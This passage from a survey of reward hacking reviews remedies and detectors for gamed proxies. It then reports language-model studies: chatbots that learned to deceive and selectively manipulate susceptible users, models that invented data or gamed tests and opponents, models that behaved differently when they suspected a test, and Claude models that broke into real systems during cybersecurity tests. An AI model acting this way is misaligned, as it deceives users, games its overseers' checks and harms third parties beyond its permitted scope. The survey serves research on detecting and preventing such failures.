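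Many corrections to the proxy would fit the same choices, so the algorithm favors those that leave the proxy unchanged where it ranked runs as the person did. Where the rankings differed, the algorithm lowers the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one. In the traffic simulation, it reduces the reward when cars wait on the ramp rather than adding reward for ordinary driving.

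In the traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomato simulations, the repaired proxies matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. The alternatives included penalties like those of Laidlaw and colleagues and rewards learned from scratch. This held even when the reference policy was an untrained network, so the method depends far less on that policy than a penalty does. However, each method had only three training runs, and in the glucose simulation much longer training on the repaired proxy eventually made results worse again. This fits the view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that developers need to combine remedies, because weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward, and a reshaped reward still fails under excessive optimisation.

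### Stopping early

A developer could also stop training before performance on the goal starts to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that waiting for the proxy to level off may be too late. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not require measuring the goal during training.

Their rule comes from picturing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Within this region, every reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. For example, on a flat map the proxy might rise fastest to the north and the goal 60 degrees east of north. Training starts inside the region and heads north, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the goal.

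When training reaches the edge, it can only move along it. If the edge runs north-west, the path points 105 degrees away from the goal's direction, so each unit of distance raises the proxy score by 0.71 but lowers the goal score by 0.26. The proxy and its angle to the goal have not changed, but the goal score starts to fall because no policies are available directly to the north.

To use the rule, a designer must supply θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in open space. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87 and the gain has dropped from 1 to 0.71, so training stops at the edge. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem states it correctly.)

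The rule is cautious, so it gives up some reward. If the edge had run north-east, sliding along it would have added 0.97 to the goal per unit of distance. But the proxy's gain would still have been 0.71, so training would have stopped in the same place.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grids, randomly generated worlds and branching trees, with many pairs of goals and proxies. Without the rule, performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, this never happened, but between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. The guarantee no longer holds if θ is too small, but if θ is too large, training only stops sooner than necessary. In large environments, estimating how often a policy visits each state can require a lot of computation and be imprecise.

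They also found that myopic agents suffered milder declines. *MONA* (2025) uses short-sightedness by limiting how far ahead an agent plans instead of how long it trains. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It receives no reward from later steps, so it has no reason to learn a long plan that the overseer does not understand. A recommender trained this way would not learn to show readers unwelcome posts to polarise them later, unless the overseer approved of each post. It could still game the next click or the approval score itself. *MONA* leaves this risk in place because single-step gaming is easier to deal with.

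### Constraints in place of penalties

A penalty sets a price for bad behaviour, and an agent will pay it whenever the behaviour earns more than it costs. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit instead. A common way to enforce it is to adjust the weight of a penalty, λ, during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − K)).

Here C is the measured amount of bad behaviour, K is the limit and α controls how quickly the weight changes. *IR³* (2026) proposes this for language models, after splitting an estimate of the model's reward into a clean part and a part earned by hacking. The weight rises while hacking exceeds the limit and decreases when hacking falls below it.

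*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot that moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, and the goal is the amount of dirt delivered to the bin. A robot trained only on the proxy covered two cells and delivered no dirt.

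Osei then gave the robot one penalty point each time it covered dirt, and one if it was still carrying dirt at the end. In this world, the total sensor gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the penalty points. A hard limit of K points would therefore guarantee that the dirt delivered is at least the sensor gain minus K. If K were zero, the entire sensor gain would come from delivered dirt.

The experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost rather than a hard limit. This was enough because covering a cell gains only 1 on the sensor. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units of dirt. It also trained for longer, on 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero. The result therefore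 depended heavily on the demonstrations, and the experiment cannot show what the penalty would achieve alone. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because both robots start from the same layout and finish with a reading of 23, but the paper lists their gains as 2 and 3.

The guarantee depends on knowing every exploit in advance. Osei could list them because the world was built with exactly two. A robot that could also block the sensor's view could raise its proxy score without penalty, and the equation would no longer hold. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. For a known exploit, though, a direct ban can work better than a general penalty, as it did when researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early.

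### Detecting a policy that games its reward

If training cannot prevent gaming, a developer may still be able to detect it before deployment. Pan and colleagues built a test of such detection, called Polynomaly, from policies they had trained in the traffic and epidemic simulations. One researcher labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its score on the goal, and the team left out ambiguous policies. A detector receives an unlabelled policy and a trusted one, usually a smaller network with reasonable results. At regular intervals during a run, it compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. It then combines the differences into one score, either their average or their range.

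The researchers measured detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The three detectors below use two standard measures of distance between probability distributions, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger.

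| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, weighting error | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed counted only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, weighting error | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

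Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors based on averages performed close to chance on the task in which large networks learned to block the ramp, the clearest case of gaming in the set. Averages may miss a policy that departs from the trusted one at only a few decisive moments, which would explain why the detector based on the range did better on that task and on the epidemic task. The detectors also compare only actions, so they have the same weakness as action-based penalties.

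The samples are very small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. Even with a high AUROC, a developer would still have to decide where to set the alarm threshold. The detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it is harmful, so a much better policy could also trigger the alarm. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the policy would then be optimised against the detector, so the detector would have to resist gaming.

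### Choosing the settings without seeing the goal

In these simulations, researchers often use the goal to tune a remedy as well as to score it. The results above from Laidlaw and colleagues are for whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the goal. A designer who deployed the method would have to choose the strength without knowing that score. But penalties on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so a designer using them is less likely to choose badly.

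Liu and colleagues chose the correlation r without using the goal, by picking the value that gave the best worst-case score. Their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But the worst case depends on r, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case matters when the true correlation is unknown.

In the experiments on repairing proxies, a program with access to the goal supplied the comparisons, with some random errors, because expert judges would have cost too much. The performance of several competing methods rose and fell as they received more comparisons. Researchers can identify the best round because they can measure performance against the goal, but a designer without that measure might deploy one of the worst.

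A partial substitute is to measure the goal accurately but infrequently. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expensive expert judgements to estimate the angle between proxy and goal, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends protecting some evidence of quality from the optimiser and using it to decide when to stop. That evidence has to be better than the proxy and remain better under optimisation pressure. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the goal in their language-model experiment, but did not train a policy on it for comparison because they had found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack that model too.

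## Language models trained and tested in simulated settings

A language model can find an exploit by reading the program that scores it, whereas a game-playing agent usually finds one by trial and error, as the boat found its lagoon. In a test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them was empty. The model opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of each answer, and made up a summary of the missing article in the correct format.

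Language models can game a task on their first attempt, without practice, because they already know a good deal about tests, games and readers from earlier training and can reason in writing about how someone will score their work. Sometimes they also work out that they are being tested. Researchers therefore study them in two ways. Some train a model on a proxy, as they would any other agent, while others give a finished model a chance to cheat and count how often it does. In the second kind of study the model may receive no reward, so any cheating comes from habits it already has.

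### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each task starts from a real Amazon product description, political candidate's biography or news article. The model turns it into a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.

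The language model GPT-4o-mini plays all 20 personas in the audience. Each persona has a short biography, and some are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona reads two competing messages, writes down its thoughts and picks one of the messages.

El and Zou used two methods to train Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same text, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each persona in the audience thought of the messages. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new texts per task.

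Their best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is in percentage points, because the audience preferred the trained model's post in 57.5% of comparisons and 50% would be a tie. The 188.6% is a relative increase. The share of posts flagged as disinformation rose by 3.1 percentage points, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to about 49 of 1,024 posts. Nearly tripling the rate would matter on a large social network, but more than 95% of the trained model's posts were still not flagged as disinformation.

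| Task | Model and method | Wins against untrained version | Behaviour flagged | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
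| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The paper's abstract gives similar pairs of figures for sales and elections, but each pair combines results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from the Llama model trained by rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the version trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen.

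A larger model, GPT-4o, flagged messages by answering a fixed question about each one. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. One article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. This counts as disinformation, and so would a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, but a false claim without numbers would not. For populism, GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "take back". El and Zou checked each question by hand on 20 messages, and GPT-4o's labels mostly agreed with theirs, except that it missed four of ten cases of encouragement of unsafe behaviour. It is hard to tell from such small samples how many of the 17 flagged posts from the untrained model were inaccurate.

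Training made the Llama model's social media posts more popular and reduced the share with unsupported numbers, which weakens the claim that success with an audience requires deception. Even the trained Qwen model invented fewer numbers than the untrained Llama model, so the choice of model mattered more here than the training.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with personas defined by randomly chosen age, sex, education, income and type of area. All the trained models again beat their untrained versions. Bad behaviour rose in 13 of 20 measurements, compared with 18 of 20 with the original personas. Populist language rose in every case, but encouragement of unsafe behaviour mostly fell.

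The experiment compares trained models only with untrained ones. Adding models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning itself. Real readers may also react differently from GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou note that people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which could reduce the incentive to invent facts.

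### Finding the susceptible users

El and Zou's personas voted as a group, so the models learned whatever style appealed to the majority. A chatbot talks to one person at a time and can treat each user differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The conversations included therapy-style chats and requests for help with bookings.

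The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. A booking assistant, for example, could tell a user that a reservation had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error. In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The chatbots learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulated them but behaved appropriately with everyone else.

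To see why training can favour this, suppose an honest reply earns a rating of 5 from every user, and a manipulative reply earns 9 from a susceptible user and 2 from anyone else.

| Policy | Average rating if 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 5.00 |
| Manipulates everyone | 2.14 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 5.08 |

The selective policy has the highest average rating, though it is only slightly above the honest policy's. It is also hard to detect. A tester who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a two-in-three chance of seeing no manipulation. The average rating would not reveal the problem either, because it goes up slightly.

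Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter manipulative replies out of the training data. These remedies helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes produced subtler manipulation. Because the researchers invented the susceptible users, the experiment shows that a model can find such people but not how common they are. Companies do collect ratings from their users, however, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

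### Gaming without further training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested finished models in eight settings, most of which imitate office work. The two coding settings differ only in difficulty and share a row in the table.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link from hostile customers |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
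| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Logging invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy and hard | Passing a test that expects a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that will score highly |
| Multiple choice, reward offered | Picking a harmful action that earns a high reward |

Two of the settings measure gaming as the difference between two rates, to allow for ordinary mistakes. If a model leaves out the feedback link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20%. The email test compares how often the model hides a recommendation for a new email assistant with how often it hides one for an unrelated chat tool.

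Every leading model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Further training in reasoning raised the gaming rate in all four pairs of models tested, by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. The increase was probably larger on coding tasks because developers do much of this training on coding problems, where a model may already have learned to satisfy faulty tests.

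In some of the settings, apparent gaming may be a misunderstanding, because a model may treat information about which answer scores highest as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their tasks may contain such ambiguities, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, which would not happen if the instructions confused every model.

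*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants the exploits in advance, which avoids having to judge each case. A model plays text versions of games such as Wordle and Battleship, and can also browse a set of files. In single-player games, one file may contain the answer, and another may reveal a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, one file contains the opponent's instructions, and anything the model writes in another appears in the opponent's view of the game. A program records whenever the model uses one of these exploits. The table shows the share of attempts, each lasting three games, in which a model used an exploit at least once.

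| Model | Reads answer | Uses bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Writes to opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 24% | 40% | 27% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Mean of 12 models | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% | 17% |

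A model's rate for one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs least but was by far the most likely to interfere with its opponent. Lack of skill also does not fully explain hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won similar shares of the games they played without hacking (58% and 57%), yet GLM-5.1 hacked nearly three times as often. Small differences in the table mean little, because each model had only about 25 attempts at the games with bugs.

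These counts may also include innocent behaviour. The instructions did not forbid opening other files, so a model might open one while exploring, and a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. However, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* quotes written reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them. The paper also reports sequences of ten Wordle games in which the model kept a memory of earlier games. Once a model had read a hidden answer, it almost always did so again. This may simply be because its memory now included where to find the answers, although the paper calls hacking "addictive".

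### Old gridworlds, new agents

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017 into text and gave them to four language models. The instructions described the grid and the available moves but not the objective. Each cell below lists the observed reward (the proxy) first and the hidden goal score second.

| World | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
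|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the way | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Absent supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In the box world, a hidden penalty took away 5 or 10 points for leaving a box where nobody could push it back. The models lost between 6.4 and 9.5 points to this penalty on average, so they usually left the box stranded. They also scored well on the proxy, which makes this the clearest case of specification gaming in the table.

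The results from the other worlds are harder to interpret. In the supervisor world, a shortcut crosses a forbidden area, and the proxy reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. An agent that gamed the proxy would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. These models took it in both cases and lost proxy reward whenever the supervisor was present, which looks more like a failure to understand the penalty than like gaming.

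The boat race rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles as it goes round a track. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile, while Qwen3 Thinking completed laps and scored higher on both the proxy and the goal. Çağatan and Zhao present GPT-5-mini's loop as an exploit, but it was a bad way to collect even the proxy reward, unlike the original boat's circles in the lagoon.

A model can also score well by accident. In another simulated world, the agent may be interrupted on its way to the target unless it first disables the interruption. Qwen3 Thinking scored 41.3 on the goal because it did not resist being interrupted, but its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

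Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the proxy, which widened the gap between proxy and goal. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine quickly and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Encouraging them to explore did not solve the problem.

### Telling a model not to cheat

Unlike a boat-racing agent, a language model can read, so a developer can ask it not to game the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added instructions that forbade the specific exploit in each setting. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost disappeared in the sales setting but changed much less in the coding ones. The researchers warn that these instructions were unusually good, because a developer cannot name a loophole they do not know about.

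General prohibitions also help. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, every model hacked less when told to follow the rules, and even less when the instructions explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour, but none of these instructions eliminated hacking. Threats had little effect. Claude and Gemini hacked less when told they would be replaced if they lost than when only told to win.

Stating the goal can also help. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3 Instruct that its objective in the boat race was to complete laps, its goal score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They emphasise that this is still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3 Thinking achieved without being told. However, that one sentence closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so not being told the goal caused much of Qwen3 Instruct's original failure.

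A model may need permission to give up on a task that cannot be done honestly. In the data-entry setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not solve. The rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still invented them 7% of the time. A similar option worked less well in the coding settings.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a more serious case by accident. A configuration error had made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert, but the model did no damage.

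### When a model suspects a test

Unlike an agent in a gridworld, which has no concept of being tested, a language model has been trained on text about AI evaluations and may recognise a test from details such as an email that is too convenient or a company that is too thinly described. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

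The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and b its rate in the rest. The test measures

m = sa + (1 − s)b.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test cases, and misbehaves in 1% of those cases and 25% of the rest. The measured rate of misbehavior would be about 2%. If the model never suspected a test in real use, and otherwise behaved as it did in the test cases where it suspected nothing, it would misbehave 25% of the time. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

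UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The older models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study very rarely mentioned the possibility. That was a lower limit on how often they suspected a test, because a model may suspect one without writing it down, and several companies show outsiders only part of a model's reasoning or none.

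A model may consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on it by examining activity inside the model as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the results. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice that the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has an estimate related to s in the formula, but a developer also needs to know the difference between a and b.

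Researchers can estimate that difference by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so tests of the unaltered model had made it look safer in those scenarios than it was.

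### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

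*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one case, software a model had published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. During part of that test, the model recognised that it had entered an account unconnected with the exercise and stopped, so evidence that the systems were real sometimes changed its behaviour.

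Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These numbers do not give a rate of misbehaviour, because in most of the transcripts the model was not in a comparable position.

The testers' mistake resembles a bug in a physics simulator, since they had assumed a boundary that did not exist. It also makes the models' behaviour harder to judge, because the instructions had given the models a false reason to think that nobody would be harmed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

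In a separate incident, UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the model had simply believed that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers rebuilt the test as a closed simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly about the scope of the test, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from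 other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

In the rebuilt test the targets really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even though its reasons were bad. However, its answers to direct questions did not match what it had written while attacking, which is evidence against the explanation that it attacked because it had recognised the simulation and knew no one would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

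## Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A feed that polarises simulated users is evidence about real feeds only if several assumptions hold, and each can fail separately. The table lists five of them for the simulation of 30 political posts, in which a recommender learned user tampering. It showed partisans unpopular posts from the other side and later collected extra clicks.

| Assumption | In the simulation | On a real platform |
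|---|---|---|
| The system optimises the same proxy | One point per click | The company may also count ratings, complaints or return visits |
| The optimiser is comparable | Simple Q-learning, trained on five users | A much larger system learns from noisier records |
| People respond as the simulated users do | Opposing posts make partisans more partisan, on average | Opposing posts may harden, soften or bore people |
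| Nobody corrects the system | Users stay for all 30 posts and the rules never change | Users can leave, and engineers or regulators can step in |
| People would count the measured change as harm | Users click more on their own side's posts | A reader may see the same change as a growing interest in politics |

If one assumption fails, the real feed may still be harmful, but the simulation is no longer evidence of that. Even if each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is only 33%.

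The assumption that simulated users behave like real ones is especially hard to check. A roboticist can run a policy on the physical robot and compare its score with the one from simulation, but a simulated user usually doesn't correspond to a real person whose behaviour researchers could measure.

How closely simulated users need to match real ones depends on whether the simulation is meant to show that a failure can happen, explain how it happens or estimate how often it does. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) contrast two models in *Simulation as Experiment*. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a physical model of San Francisco Bay to find out whether a dam would improve the water supply. Because they needed an answer about a specific place, the engineers calibrated the model's pumps with measurements from the bay. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows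 that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a simulated town into separate groups. The model resembles no real city, but its simplicity makes the cause easy to see.

A model like Schelling's shows that one mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but other mechanisms could produce it too. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that his model leaves out social scientists' usual explanations for segregation, such as structural racism and discriminatory lending. The simulation of political posts also shows only that one mechanism is sufficient. To estimate how often real feeds polarise people, researchers would need a simulation closer to the bay model, with realistic numbers of each type of reader and realistic reactions from each.

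### The amplification paradox

In audits of YouTube, automated accounts that blindly followed recommendations drifted towards extreme videos. However, records of real people's browsing suggested that viewers mostly reach such videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a small simulation in which both findings are true.

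The simulation has 600 users, ordered from left-wing to right-wing, and 600 items on five topics: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centrist, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each user values the items on a topic by a fixed amount, called the user's utility for that topic. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. Under the model's formula, the most right-wing user would pick a far-right item about 59% of the time when choosing freely from the whole catalogue, while a user in the middle would almost never pick one.

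The recommender has no information about topics. It finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to the current user's and shows 20 new items that those users tended to consume. All users first choose according to their preferences, for an average of 60 rounds each, which gives the recommender a record to work from. The researchers then pick a user, replace that user's history with a single item and let the user start again.

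In one experiment, these restarted users chose at random from the recommendations, like the automated accounts in an audit. Whatever item they started with, the recommender showed them more and more from both extremes. For users who started with a far-right item, far-right items rose from about 13% of recommendations, close to their 12.5% share of the catalogue, to about 17% in 20 steps. This drift probably happens because the extreme topics are small. Fans of a topic with only 75 items have mostly consumed the same ones, so those items score highly whenever such fans are among the ten similar users.

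In the other experiment, users chose according to their preferences. The researchers compared what users consumed with what they would have chosen from the whole catalogue, as a stand-in for having no recommender. On average, users consumed less far-left and far-right content with the recommender than without it. Most users skipped the niche items, and the recommender then offered fewer of them. Users who wanted extreme content got less of it than they would have chosen, which may be why such people turn to subscriptions and other websites.

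Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their model an "existence proof". They tried only one set of parameters, and wanted to show that the two findings can be compatible, not to reproduce YouTube. The simulated users' tastes never change, so no recommender could polarise them. The model shows that an audit that clicks at random can mislead researchers about what people watch, but it cannot test whether recommendations gradually change what people want.

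### Bots with real histories

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested YouTube itself. It used bots, automated accounts that copied real people, to compare what a person watched with what the same person would have watched by following recommendations. The viewing histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans who let a research company record their desktop browsing. The researchers selected 125 histories, 93 of them from viewers who watched far-right channels, and ran four bots on each.

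All four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. The first then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The second always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. For the bot that followed the top recommendation, each additional far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003 on a scale where the standard deviation is 0.08, so 20 more videos widened it by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

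In another experiment, bots with a far-right watch history began watching the videos a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to adapt but did not slow the sidebar.

These results agree only partly with the simulated audit. In both, someone who blindly follows recommendations sees less extreme content than a committed extremist would choose. But the simulated random choosers drifted steadily towards the extremes, while the YouTube bots showed no clear trend over their 60 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggest that some earlier audits gave their bots far more extreme histories than any real person has. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019, and their study covers only the period after that.

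The bots that copied people do not show what those people would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. The viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, when the viewers were already using the recommender, so it had probably suggested some of the videos. If years of recommendations had made a viewer more partisan, this method would count the result as the viewer's own preference. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the sidebar does not pull everyone towards extremes within an evening, but much weaker evidence that it does not slowly change their tastes. The bots also went through several months of viewing in two or three days, which might have affected how YouTube responded.

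### Small choices, opposite conclusions

Results from simulated users can also mislead because of how researchers measure those users. Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations of filter bubbles, in which people see an increasingly narrow range of content that suits their existing tastes. Two pointed to the recommender as the cause, and two to users' own habits. In one of the latter two, recommendations prevented the narrowing.

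The disagreement is partly about terms, because some of the researchers measured how similar one user's successive choices were, and others measured how similar different users were to each other. A recommender that broadened what each person consumes while making everyone consume the same things would look good on the first measure and bad on the second.

When Winecoff and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the simulations, they found that its result depended on one line in a program of several hundred. The simulation paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the two consumed in common. The original researchers judged similarity by the recommender's estimates of users' tastes, which change each time it retrains. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairs were based on users' true tastes. With estimated tastes, every recommender made users more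 alike than an ideal recommender would, but with true tastes, two of the standard recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did. Both ways of judging similarity are reasonable, and a reader who saw only one of the results would have no reason to doubt it.

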